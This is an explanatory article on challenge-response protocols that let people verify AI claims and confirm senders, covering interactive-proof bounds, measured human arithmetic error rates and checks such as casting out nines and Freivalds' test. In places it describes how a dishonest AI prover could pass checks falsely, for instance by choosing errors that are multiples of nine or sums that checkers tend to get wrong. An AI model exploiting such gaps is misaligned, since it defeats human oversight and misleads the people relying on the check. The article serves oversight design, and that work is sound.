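# Human-checkable challenge-response protocols for verifying AI behaviour: what people can reliably compute

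## What a challenge-response check asks of the person who runs it

In a challenge-response protocol, one party poses a question or sets a task, the other answers, and the first compares the answer with something they can look up or work out for themselves. Banks, armies and websites use such protocols to decide whom to let in. Computer scientists use them to study which answers from a powerful, untrusted machine a weaker one can verify. A newer use is checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Someone who could never redo an AI system's work, or who cannot tell a colleague's message from a machine's imitation of it, may still be able to pose a challenge and check the reply. The test is only as reliable as that person's ability to remember, calculate and compare without error.

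Suppose a woman says she can tell tap water from bottled water by taste, and her host doubts it. Out of her sight, he tosses a coin, fills a glass from the tap for heads or from the bottle for tails, and writes down which he used. She drinks and names the water, and he compares her answer with his note. The glass is the challenge, her answer is the response, and the comparison is the check. Together they make one round. The woman is the prover, who makes the claim and answers the challenges, and her host is the verifier, or checker, who poses them and decides whether to believe her. When people check AI systems, the prover is usually the AI system, which may be wrong or dishonest, and the verifier is a person.

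If the guest cannot taste any difference she has to guess, and half her guesses will be right. One round therefore tells the host very little. But a guesser gets through five rounds in a row only about 3% of the time, and through ten only once in 1,024. The highest probability that one correctly executed check passes a false claim is the false-pass bound, written *q*. Here *q* is 1/2, and as long as it holds in every round, whatever happened in the rounds before, a false claim survives *n* rounds with probability at most *q* multiplied by itself *n* times. (The coin does real work here. If the host simply alternated, a guesser could pick up the pattern.)

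The host makes a false acceptance if he believes a guest who is guessing, and a false rejection if he turns away a guest whose claim is true. Suppose the guest never errs, but the host writes down the wrong water in one round out of twenty and stops believing her at the first mismatch. She then gets through ten rounds only 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time he rejects a true claim because of his own recording mistakes. A protocol is sound to the degree that false acceptance is unlikely whatever the prover does, and complete to the degree that false rejection is unlikely when the prover is honest. Adding rounds made the host's test sounder but, because he makes mistakes, less complete.

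### Testing a claim and confirming a sender

People use challenges for two purposes that are easily confused. One is to find out whether a claim is true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser uses the schedule to write a complete list of requirements. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and its room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. She picks one requirement at random, asks the LLM for the relevant schedule entries, and compares them with the original records. If she picks the requirement that a speaker named Lee not be in two sessions at once, and Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule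 fails the check no matter how well the LLM argues.

A spot check tests one item drawn at random from a complete list. If at least one of the list's *J* requirements fails, the draw finds a failure with probability at least 1/*J*, so the false-pass bound *q* is 1 − 1/*J*. This bound is weak when the list is long. A schedule that fails one of 200 requirements has a 99.5% chance of passing each round, and the organiser would need 598 passed rounds to push false acceptance below 5%. She would do better to read the whole list once. If the schedule fails 20 of the 200 requirements, 29 rounds are enough.

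The other job is to confirm that a message or an approval came from the party it names. Suppose a clerk receives a note in the finance director's name asking her to release a payment. An AI system could have written it, or altered it on the way. She can't tell from the wording who sent it, so she has to find out whether the sender holds something that only the director holds, usually a shared secret. A password is the simplest version, but anyone who overhears it can use it again. Using a fresh challenge each time prevents this. The United States military has a paper cipher that does this when better methods are unavailable. Both sides carry a list that pairs three-letter challenges with random three-letter replies, and the party asking picks a challenge at random. The list ordinarily expires after 24 hours. An eavesdropper who hears one exchange learns nothing that helps with a different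 challenge.

Testing a claim and confirming who sent it can each succeed where the other fails, since the real director may approve a fraudulent invoice and an impostor may forward a valid one. To test a claim, the organiser needs a draw that the prover cannot predict and records that it cannot alter, but she has nothing to keep secret once she has announced the draw. The clerk and the director must keep a secret, perhaps in their heads if they distrust their computers, and keep using it while others may be listening.

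### What a passed check leaves open

A pass in either job is evidence about a claim or a record, not about what the AI system was trying to do. The organiser whose spot checks all pass has learned something about the schedule, but she still does not know whether the system would have lied to her if it had expected no checks. Asking the system to explain itself does not settle this question because, as Zhang and colleagues note from earlier research, a model's account of its reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer. Their aim is "verifiability without transparency", which means having grounds for accepting a claim that do not depend on seeing inside the system that made it. Similarly, the clerk can tell from a correct reply that the sender had the code, but not whether the director read what he approved or whether somebody stole the list.

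A pass also applies only to the record that was checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The damage is therefore probably slight, but the computer's check did not cover the proof that mathematicians were reading.

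The person running a check can also misread its error rate. "False acceptance of at most 5%" means that at most 5% of false claims get through, not that an accepted claim is 95% likely to be true. A protocol might accept every true claim and 5% of false ones. If half of 1,000 claims are false, it accepts 525, of which 25 are false. If 950 are false, it accepts 50 true claims and 47 or 48 false ones, so nearly half of what it accepts is false. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about the running score in their protocol, which grows with every passed check but is not the probability that the claim is true.

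### When checking is easier than producing

A challenge-response check depends on some tasks being much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 is tedious by hand, because someone who tries the primes in order must get to the twenty-fourth, 89, before one divides evenly. Checking that 89 times 97 makes 8,633 takes one multiplication. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes the same division of labour for arguments. The prover constructs the entire proof, and the verifier confirms one step at a time, which is far easier than judging the whole.

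It does not hold for everything, as a release by OpenAI shows. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with an announcement titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof and that OpenAI concedes some of the others could contain errors. Some did, and OpenAI withdrew the first manuscripts less than 24 hours after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's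 *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof.

A referee may need months to check one of the manuscripts that lacks a Lean proof, and may fail, although the model spent only about three hours on it. Infobae relays the story of a specialist who could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, and claims in a section heading that verification is not always easier than generation. That seems right for long proofs in prose. A Lean proof makes verification easier again because a computer checks the steps, and the reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. How easy the work is to check therefore depends on the form in which the prover delivers it, and a designer can require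 a form that is easier to check.

### The ideal verifier and the human one

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalised such exchanges in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little. The verifier may toss coins and ask questions over several rounds, and the protocol must be sound and complete. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory (one that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size), even if the computation would take an extremely long time.

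This verifier is limited only in computing power. Because it is an algorithm, it runs the thousandth check exactly as it ran the first, whereas a person can misread a time, lose count or get bored.

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, Zhang and Sedoc (2025) made a person the verifier and an LLM the prover. To carry over the classical guarantees, they assumed an "Effective Verifier", which Sedoc and colleagues summarise as a person who can confirm valid responses and identify errors within a fatigue limit, a finite number of rounds *T*. Under this assumption, a false claim survives all *T* rounds with probability at most *q*ᵀ. The verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − *p*ᵀ, where *p* is the chance in each round that the verifier asks for more instead of accepting. More rounds reduce both errors, so only fatigue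 limits how many to run. If *p* and *q* are both 1/2, five rounds hold each error to about 3% and ten rounds to about 0.1%.

The host with the bad notes made mistakes from the first glass, not only after he reached some limit, and every extra round gave a true claim another chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 guarantees assume an idealised verifier and independent rounds. Their 2026 model gives the person an execution reliability, *c*, which is the lowest probability that they carry out one check correctly, and they prove error guarantees for this fallible checker. However, the theorems take *c* as given, so its value has to come from elsewhere. The paper's simulations cannot provide it, because a second LLM played the verifier and no human took part.

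Those simulations draw on experiments by Sedoc and colleagues, which illustrate what can happen when questions are too hard for the verifier. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defended its answers to hard exam questions against challenges from a smaller verifier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 84% of the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were correct, roughly 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader set, the accepted answers were correct less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's lack of knowledge in the subjects. The prover was defending its best answer, so a dishonest prover might have made the results worse. An experiment between two models can't show how often a human checker would fail in the same way.

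A designer therefore has to start by measuring how much people can hold in mind and calculate without error. The next steps are to choose a check that is easy to carry out and hard to pass falsely, draw challenges that the AI system cannot predict, and set the number of rounds to allow for the checker's mistakes. Large claims need to be split into questions that a person can answer, sometimes with a second AI system arguing the opposite side. To confirm who sent a message, the designer also needs a secret that the person can memorise, a rule for using it to answer challenges, and a procedure that works even if the machine in between is compromised. The designer then has to test the checkers and keep them accurate.

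## How much a person can hold in mind and calculate without error

The organiser who checks whether Lee has to be in two places at once only reads and compares four clock times. A finance director who answers a challenge by adding up memorised digits must recall each digit, keep a running total and remember his place in the list, and he can make a mistake at any of these steps. His execution reliability, *c*, depends on how often he does. The evidence comes from psychologists who study memory and arithmetic and from cryptographers who study passwords. Their experiments did not involve AI systems, but adding 7 and 8 is equally hard whether a person or an AI sets the problem.

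### What short-term memory holds

A chunk is whatever a person keeps in short-term memory as one item, such as a digit, a word or a position in a list. Someone who recognises 1945 as the year the Second World War ended can remember its digits as one chunk instead of four.

The psychologist George Miller gave the best-known figure for how much people can hold in mind in 1956: seven chunks, plus or minus two. He was more careful about it than many who quote him. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* recounts that he asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people can recall about as many chunks as they can tell apart categories, six or seven. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later data and put the figure at four, plus or minus one. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* attributes the difference to long-term memory and grouping, which help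 people recall more and which Cowan's figure excludes as far as possible.

The number drops further when people cannot rehearse. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently repeat a list recalled about three chunks, regardless of the list's length or whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. Packing more into each chunk helps, but only up to a point. According to *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recall tends to get worse as a list gains items even if the number of chunks stays the same, and in the model that best fits the data, some chunks break down into their components.

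Calculating uses the same memory as holding items in mind. *The Complexity of Human Computation* (Blum and Vempala, 2017) models what people can compute in their heads and allows at most three chunks during a calculation, preferably two. Blum and Vempala base this limit on what they have found usable, not on an experiment, and guess that the other chunks in Miller's figure may be in use for something else. *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2014) gives a more specific reason for allowing three. A person adding a row of digits needs one slot for the running total, one for the next digit, and a free one in which to do the addition.

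The limit is also close to what Chen and Cowan found without rehearsal, and calculating probably interferes with rehearsal. A designer who counts on seven chunks is assuming that the person has nothing else to do while remembering them.

### How often adults get sums wrong

Adults know some results by heart, such as 2 × 3, and need a procedure for others, such as 36 × 58. *Looking into the Calculating Mind* (Goettfried and Zamarian, 2025), a review of eye-tracking research, treats memorised results and procedures as separate kinds of knowledge. Most of the useful error rates come from problems between these two kinds, where an adult adds two numbers of one or two digits each.

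Carrying makes such sums harder. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, gave men in a brain scanner 96 additions, which they answered by pressing a button to choose between the right total and a wrong one. The 16 men in the analysis chose wrongly in 10% of the problems with a carry (27 + 48) and 6% of those without (21 + 48). Carrying also added about a quarter of a second to an answer that otherwise took 1.9 seconds. The size of the total mattered about as much, with errors in 11% of problems with totals above 60 and 6% of those with totals below 40.

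The men's actual arithmetic was probably worse than this. A man who had lost track could still guess right half the time, and the researchers left out a seventeenth participant because he got a third of the problems wrong.

The men's false acceptance rate was 10% when the wrong total differed from the right one by ten, and 6% when it differed by two. A dishonest prover would therefore have deceived them more often by changing the tens digit than the units digit.

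A checker at work is often thinking about something else. In *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017) tested 39 undergraduates on sums of two numbers. Half of the sums included a number between 13 and 29. In some blocks the students only added, while in others they also listened to a string of animal names and clicked a mouse whenever the same animal came up twice in a row.

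Students who broke a sum into easier ones (8 + 9 as 8 + 10 − 1) got 5% wrong when they only added and 9% wrong when they also had to remember the last animal. When they counted up from the first number, errors rose from 3% to 8%. Answering straight from memory was fastest, at 0.8 seconds, but least accurate, with errors rising from 10% to 16%. Some of those errors probably came from sums they did not know by heart but had to answer anyway. Even so, a designer should tell checkers to work a sum out rather than trust the first number that comes to mind.

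Roughly half of the loss of accuracy came from doing two things at once, because accuracy already fell when the students only had to click at the word "dog". The kind of second task also matters. Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014), in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, had students add while they either said random letters aloud, one a second, or remembered where four red dots had been on a grid. Saying letters made their sums less accurate, while remembering the dots only slowed them down. A checker can therefore probably remember a place on a page while adding, but should not have to talk or follow a conversation. A chatbot that keeps producing text while the person calculates might reduce accuracy as much as saying random letters did, though these experiments did not test this.

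### A sum that most students get wrong

In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, Giannouli (2013) asked 300 university students to add eight numbers in their heads and write down only the final total. The numbers appeared one after another on a screen: 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000 and 10.

The running total goes 1,000, 1,040, 2,040, 2,070, 3,070, 3,090, 4,090, and then 4,100. Only 70 of the 300 students wrote 4,100, while 184 wrote 5,000 and 46 wrote something else. Those who wrote 5,000 presumably reached 4,090 and then, following the pattern of the earlier steps, treated the final 90 + 10 as a new thousand instead of a new hundred. Psychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing to follow a rule after it has stopped applying.

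Easier conditions did not reliably help. Giannouli divided the students into five groups of 60 and varied how long the numbers stayed on the screen, from 1 second to 15, and whether the 1,000s were black or red. Between 13% and 33% of each group answered correctly, but chance could explain the differences. The students could repeat 6.4 spoken digits on average, close to Miller's figure, and those who answered 5,000 had practically the same memory spans as those who answered 4,100. Students with a good mathematical background did better, but their error rate can't be calculated from the results Giannouli reports.

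The sum is designed to cause mistakes, so 77% should not be taken as the usual error rate for adding eight numbers. But it shows how badly an average error rate per addition can mislead. If everyone who answered 5,000 had correctly reached 4,090, then at least 85% of the students got the first six additions right, an average error rate of less than 3% per addition, and at least 72% of those who reached the seventh got it wrong.

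Taking a majority vote among several people would not have helped, because they tend to make the same mistake. Three students picked at random would have settled on the wrong answer, 5,000, about two times in three and on the correct answer, 4,100, only 14% of the time. Since *c* is a minimum, the designer has to look for the sum that checkers are most likely to get wrong. A prover that supplies the numbers might be able to choose that sum.

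### What each mental step costs

Blum and Vempala's model lets a designer compare mental procedures before testing any of them on people. They treat the person as a simple computer with two memories. Long-term memory is practically unlimited and fairly quick to read but slow to write, so the person fills it beforehand and only reads from it during the calculation. Short-term memory is quick to read and write but holds only two or three chunks. The challenge is a string of letters or digits, which the person reads one place at a time from left to right. They can return to the start but cannot step backwards.

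One of the two parts of the cost is preparation, which covers learning the procedure and memorising any secret it uses. Each chunk stored in long-term memory costs 1, so a list such as the alphabet costs 26, and a table that pairs each letter with a word costs 52. Random choices add to the cost. Blum and Vempala assign a cost of 78 to choosing and memorising a random digit for each of the 26 letters, made up of 26 rolls of a ten-sided die and 52 chunks. Their general formula counts each roll as about 3.3, which would make the total 138. The instructions cost their own length plus the length of enough worked examples to cover every case.

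Processing cost is what the person pays at every challenge. It counts each reading from long-term memory and each reading or writing in short-term memory. The prices are:

- 1 for pointing to an item or moving one place to the right.
- 1 for looking up a letter or digit in a memorised table.
- 1 for each digit that comes up in adding, multiplying or comparing two single digits. Keeping only the last digit of the result, 4 + 3 costs 1 and 4 + 9 costs 2, because the person has to think of 13 before keeping the 3.

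Blum and Vempala estimate that each operation takes half a second to a second. They count 4 + 9 as more work than a sum without a carry, which agrees with the carrying experiment, where carrying made the men slower and less accurate.

One of their password procedures turns a word into a single digit. The person replaces each letter with a memorised digit, then adds the digits one at a time, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In real use the digits would be assigned at random, but in this example each letter stands for the last digit of its position in the alphabet. The calculation for the word GMAIL runs as follows.

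| What the person does | Running total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Points to the first letter, G | | 1 |
| Recalls that G is 7 and makes 7 the total | 7 | 2 |
| Moves to M | 7 | 1 |
| Recalls that M is 3, adds 7 + 3 = 10, keeps 0, moves to A | 0 | 4 |
| Recalls that A is 1, adds 0 + 1 = 1, moves to I | 1 | 3 |
| Recalls that I is 9, adds 1 + 9 = 10, keeps 0, moves to L | 0 | 4 |
| Recalls that L is 2, adds 0 + 2 = 2, moves on and finds no more letters | 2 | 3 |
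| Gives the answer, 2 | | 1 |
| **Total** | | **19** |

At half a second to a second each, 19 operations take 10 to 19 seconds. Blum and Vempala's own formula gives 14 operations for a five-letter word, because it leaves out the first step and the moves from one letter to the next inside the loop. The procedure needs all three chunks: the place in the word, the digit for the current letter, and the running total.

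Blocki and colleagues instead count recalling a digit, adding two digits and finding an entry in a table as one operation each, and do not count keeping one's place. Adding five memorised digits therefore takes five recalls and four additions, or nine operations. After some practice, Jeremiah Blocki, the paper's first author, could carry out a nine-operation procedure in 7.5 seconds. The researchers conjecture that people with a moderate mathematical background could manage about one operation per second after training.

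People new to such procedures seem to be slower. Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2017), in *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, taught 66 crowd workers one of two rules for turning a website's name into a password. Both rules replace each letter with a consonant and add a fixed three-character ending. A five-letter name takes 17 operations by the study's formula. The workers needed 19 seconds to produce the resulting eight-character password with one rule and 25 with the other, or 1.1 and 1.5 seconds per operation, including typing.

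The model does not account for mistakes. Blum and Vempala call a password procedure usable if preparation takes at most two hours and a single run at most a minute, whether or not the answer is right. Blocki and colleagues do require that the person can "reliably" work out the answer, but without specifying a probability. The model also leaves out second tasks, nerves and misleading patterns, such as the one that led most of Giannouli's students to answer 5,000. Blum and Vempala point out that two usable procedures may not be usable one after the other, because the person has nowhere to keep the first result while working on the second.

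### How step errors add up

If a person has probability *e* of making an error on each step of a procedure, they complete all *k* steps without error with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ. With a 1% error rate per step, they complete nine steps correctly 91% of the time and thirty steps 74% of the time.

| Error per step | 4 steps | 9 steps | 19 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
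| 1% | 96% | 91% | 83% | 74% |
| 5% | 81% | 63% | 38% | 21% |

To complete nine steps without error 99% of the time, a person can make a mistake on only about 0.11% of steps, or one in 900. The students who added two numbers with nothing else to do had error rates of 3% to 10%. Their task was harder than adding two single digits and keeping only the last digit of the sum, and they were under time pressure. A careful checker may therefore do better, but the error rates in all these experiments were well above one in 900.

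Blum and Vempala's one-minute time limit looks generous given how errors accumulate. A person can do at least 60 operations in that time, but with a 1% chance of error in each, they would get the right answer only 55% of the time.

The formula's result also depends on what counts as a step. Adding five memorised digits takes nine steps by Blocki and colleagues' count and 19 by Blum and Vempala's, so a 1% error rate per step gives a reliability of 91% by the first count and 83% by the second. A designer who measures an error rate for one kind of step must count steps the same way when applying the formula.

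In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2016), 52 students added eleven single digits scattered over a sheet of paper, as fast as they could and with their hands flat on the table. The totals ranged from 57 to 80. The students took 38 seconds on average and got only 56% of the sums right. Eleven digits take ten additions, so this is equivalent to a 5.6% error rate per addition, including errors from skipping a digit or counting it twice. That roughly matches the 5% that Cragg and colleagues measured for single sums. When the students had to repeat the word "the" aloud, which interferes with silent rehearsal, they got 27% right, equivalent to a 12% error rate per addition.

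The formula (1 − *e*)ᵏ assumes that each step is equally likely to go wrong whatever happened before it, and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong, although two mistakes occasionally cancel out. Real errors cluster, because people lose their place or have a bad day, and some people make more errors than others. Suppose half the checkers make no errors and the other half make errors on 2% of steps. The average error rate is 1%, and over thirty steps the whole group succeeds 77% of the time, slightly better than the formula's 74%, but the error-prone half succeeds only 55% of the time.

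A designer can drop the assumption that errors are independent and get only a slightly weaker guarantee. If each step goes wrong at most a fraction *e* of the time, the chance of any mistake in *k* steps is at most *k* times *e*, whether or not the steps are independent. At 1% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake is at least 91% for nine steps and 70% for thirty. However, it is hard to establish that no step has an error rate above *e*. In Giannouli's sum, measurements of the first six additions would have badly underestimated the error rate on the seventh.

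### Paper, calculators and practice

People can do much of this work outside their heads. Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues also gave their students the eleven digits on movable wooden tokens. With the tokens, the students got 64% of the sums right instead of 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. While they repeated "the", the tokens raised their score from 27% to 45%, a difference too large to be due to chance. They also took longer with the tokens, 51 seconds rather than 42. The students still had to do every addition themselves, but they could push aside numbers they had already counted and put together pairs that were easy to add.

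Pencil and paper should help more, because the person can also write down each running total and recheck it. Blum and Vempala suggest extending their model to allow a finger for keeping one's place and a pencil without an eraser, but they give no error rates for either. A calculator does the additions, but the person still has to enter the numbers, copy the result and compare it with the prover's. None of these experiments measured how often people make mistakes in those steps. The calculator must also be one that the AI system can't control or imitate.

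The conference organiser has no secret to protect, so she can use all of these aids. The director cannot type his secret digits into a machine he distrusts, so he has to add them in his head. Blocki and colleagues designed their procedures for this situation, where the computer calculates correctly but keeps nothing private. Mental arithmetic is therefore best reserved for secrets, and should be short even then.

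Practice makes people faster. Over 15 practice logins, the crowd workers in Samadi and colleagues' study got down to 2.3 seconds per character with one rule and 3 with the other, and they needed fewer tries. A month later, those still taking part needed less than 3.5 seconds. The effect of practice on errors is much less clear. Over the whole study, the workers got 98% of passwords right with one rule and 91% with the other, but they had three tries at each and could press a button to see their secret again. About 60% of them dropped out during the study. A checker who gets one try and no reminder would do worse, but the published results do not show by how much.

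General memory training is unlikely to help. Cragg and colleagues note that it raises scores on memory tests, but that there is very little evidence it makes people better at mathematics. A designer should instead have people practise the check itself.

Choosing the right people may matter as much. In the experiment with eleven digits, the students' scores without tokens or a second task had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Each student did only five sums in that condition, so chance alone would have produced about 22 points. The remaining variation implies real differences of nearly 20 points between students. Students who were better at basic arithmetic lost less accuracy when they had to repeat a word. Those who were anxious about mathematics lost more, but only when they had no tokens to handle, so letting people handle or mark the numbers may be a simple way to widen the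 pool of possible checkers.

Designers can use the figures below as starting values. They are averages, mostly for students working quickly, so some checkers will do worse. "No figure" marks a value that can only be found by testing the intended checkers.

| Operation | Conditions | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one memorised digit, or move to the next item | Assumption by Blum and Vempala | 0.5–1 s | No figure |
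| Add two numbers by counting up | Students, Cragg and colleagues | 2.4 s; 2.8 s with a memory task | 3%; 8% with a memory task |
| Add two numbers by splitting the sum | Same students | 1.5 s; 1.9 s with a memory task | 5%; 9% with a memory task |
| Add two numbers straight from memory | Same students | 0.8 s; 1.1 s with a memory task | 10%; 16% with a memory task |
| Pick the right total out of two | Men in a scanner, Klein and colleagues | 1.9 s; 2.1 s with a carry | 6%; 10% with a carry |
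| Add eleven digits without touching them | Students, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues | 38 s; 42 s while repeating a word | 44%; 73% while repeating a word |
| Add eleven digits on movable tokens | Same students | 37 s; 51 s while repeating a word | 37%; 55% while repeating a word |
| Add eight numbers with a misleading pattern | Students, Giannouli | 1–15 s per number shown | 77% |
| Add five memorised digits, keeping the last digit | One practised author, Blocki and colleagues | 7.5 s | No figure |
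| Turn a name into a password by a memorised rule | Crowd workers with reminders, Samadi and colleagues | About 3 s per character | 2% or 9% after three tries; no figure for one try |
| Do the same sums on paper or with a calculator | | No figure | No figure |
| Compare a reply with a written record | | No figure | No figure |

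## Choosing a check that is easy to carry out and hard to pass falsely

A designer can compare candidate checks by their false-pass bound, *q*, and by how many operations the person has to carry out, since each operation is another chance to make a mistake. In the counts below, adding, subtracting, multiplying or comparing two small numbers is one operation.

These checks all test an answer without examining how the prover reached it. Blum and Kannan developed this idea for computer programs in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995), and *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) restates the definition from an earlier version of their work. A program checker takes a program and one input. If the program is right on every input, the checker almost always outputs "correct". If the program's answer to this particular input is wrong, the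 checker almost always reports a fault. Nobody has to understand the program's code. Kurt Mehlhorn says in *Certifying Algorithms* that a checker should be so simple that its correctness is obvious. When a person does the checking, the check also has to be easy to carry out, which rules out many methods that work well for machines.

### Casting out nines

Suppose an AI system claims that 4,627 × 358 = 1,656,466. The checker adds the digits of 4,627 and keeps adding until one digit remains: 4 + 6 + 2 + 7 = 19, then 1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1. In the same way, 358 gives 16 and then 7. Since 1 × 7 = 7, the digits of the answer should also reduce to 7. They add up to 34, and 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer passes.

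This is casting out nines, which the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described around 950. It works because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by nine, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The remainder of a product also depends only on the remainders of the numbers multiplied. The check takes 17 operations, while repeating the multiplication on paper and comparing the digits takes 37.

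The false answer 1,656,646 also passes. It has the same digits as the true answer in a different order, and the two differ by 180, which is 20 × 9. Casting out nines misses every error that is a multiple of nine, including any swap of digits and any 0 written in place of a 9. About one random error in nine passes. That is good enough for people checking their own sums, but a dishonest prover that knows the rule can always choose an error that is a multiple of nine. *q* is then 1, and repeating the check doesn't help because it gives the same result every time.

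A second rule, casting out elevens, catches the wrong answer 1,656,646. The checker alternately adds and subtracts the digits from the right, which gives 2 for this answer and −2 for the true one. Together, the two rules let through only one random error in 99, but a prover that knows both can pass them by adding 990 to the true answer.

Lubarov and Baylina Melé (2022) explain in *Casting out Primes* that checking a multiplication with several divisors catches every error if the divisors' least common multiple is larger than any possible error. For errors below ten million, the divisors 7, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 are enough, because their least common multiple is 66,927,861. But casting out seven divisors takes far more work than repeating the multiplication.

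### A divisor drawn after the answer

Casting out nines always uses 9 as the divisor, so the prover can choose a wrong answer that passes. The checker can fix this by drawing the divisor at random from a list of primes after the prover has committed to an answer.

Suppose the list contains the 20 primes from 7 to 83, and the checker draws 13 to test a claimed product of 4,627 and 358. Dividing them by 13 leaves remainders of 12 and 7. Multiplying these remainders gives 84, which leaves 6 when divided by 13, so a correct answer must also leave 6. The true answer, 1,656,466, leaves 6 and passes, while the false answer 1,656,646 leaves 4 and fails. The false answer would fail with any prime on the list, because it differs from the true one by 180, whose only prime divisors are 2, 3 and 5.

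A cleverer prover would choose an error divisible by many of the primes, but the size of the error limits how many. The six smallest primes on the list multiply to 7,436,429, and multiplying by the next, 29, gives more than 200 million. An error below ten million is therefore divisible by at most six of the primes, so it passes with probability at most 6/20, or 30%. To reach this limit, the prover would have to claim that the product is 9,092,895, which a rough estimate rules out. The true product must lie between 4,000 × 300 and 5,000 × 400, or 1.2 and 2 million. Any error that keeps the answer in this range is smaller than 800,000 and divisible by at most five of the primes, which lowers the bound to 25%.

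The drawback of this check is that it requires division. Dividing a seven-digit number by 13 on paper takes six steps, and in each step the checker chooses a digit, multiplies and subtracts. The whole check takes at least 38 operations.

| Check of 4,627 × 358 | Operations | Random errors that pass | False-pass bound *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the multiplication on paper | 37 | None | 0 |
| Cast out nines | 17 | 1 in 9 | 1 |
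| Cast out nines and elevens | 31 | 1 in 99 | 1 |
| Divide by a random prime from 7 to 83 | At least 38 | About 4% | 0.30 |
| Estimate the size, then divide by a random prime | At least 42 | Under 4% | 0.25 |

The random-prime check isn't worthwhile for numbers of this size, since the checker could repeat the whole multiplication with the same effort. It saves work when the numbers are long. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit multiplications, plus adding and carrying, while the random-prime check takes about 80 division steps. However, longer numbers also require a longer list of primes. An error of up to 40 digits can have 24 different prime divisors of 7 or more, so the list needs 80 primes, running up to 431, to keep *q* at or below 30%, and the checker then has to divide by three-digit numbers.

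*Polynomial modular product verification and its implications* (2021) describes a way to avoid the hard division. Michael Kaminski's method for checking products of polynomials also draws a random divisor, but only from a family whose remainders can be found with little more than addition. The counterpart for ordinary numbers is to add up digits in groups of two, three or four, which casts out 99, 999 or 9,999. This would be easier for a person than dividing by 37, but they would then have to multiply remainders of up to four digits, so it too helps only with very long numbers.

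### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a randomised way to check a much longer calculation, the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. To find the entry in a given row and column of the product *AB*, one multiplies each number in that row of *A* by the matching number in that column of *B* and adds the results. If *A* has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 1) and (2, 6), the top left entry of *AB* is 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16. The whole product has the rows (16, 20) and (13, 25).

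Suppose the prover claims instead that the product is *C*, with the rows (16, 20) and (13, 27). The checker tosses a coin for each column and writes down the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones. The checker then works out *Br*, multiplies it by *A*, and accepts if the result equals *Cr*. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) points out that multiplying a matrix by such a list means adding up the columns marked 1 in the list. With two columns, there are four possible lists.

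| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 2) | (16, 13) | (16, 13) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (1, 6) | (20, 25) | (20, 27) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (6, 8) | (36, 38) | (36, 40) | Fails |

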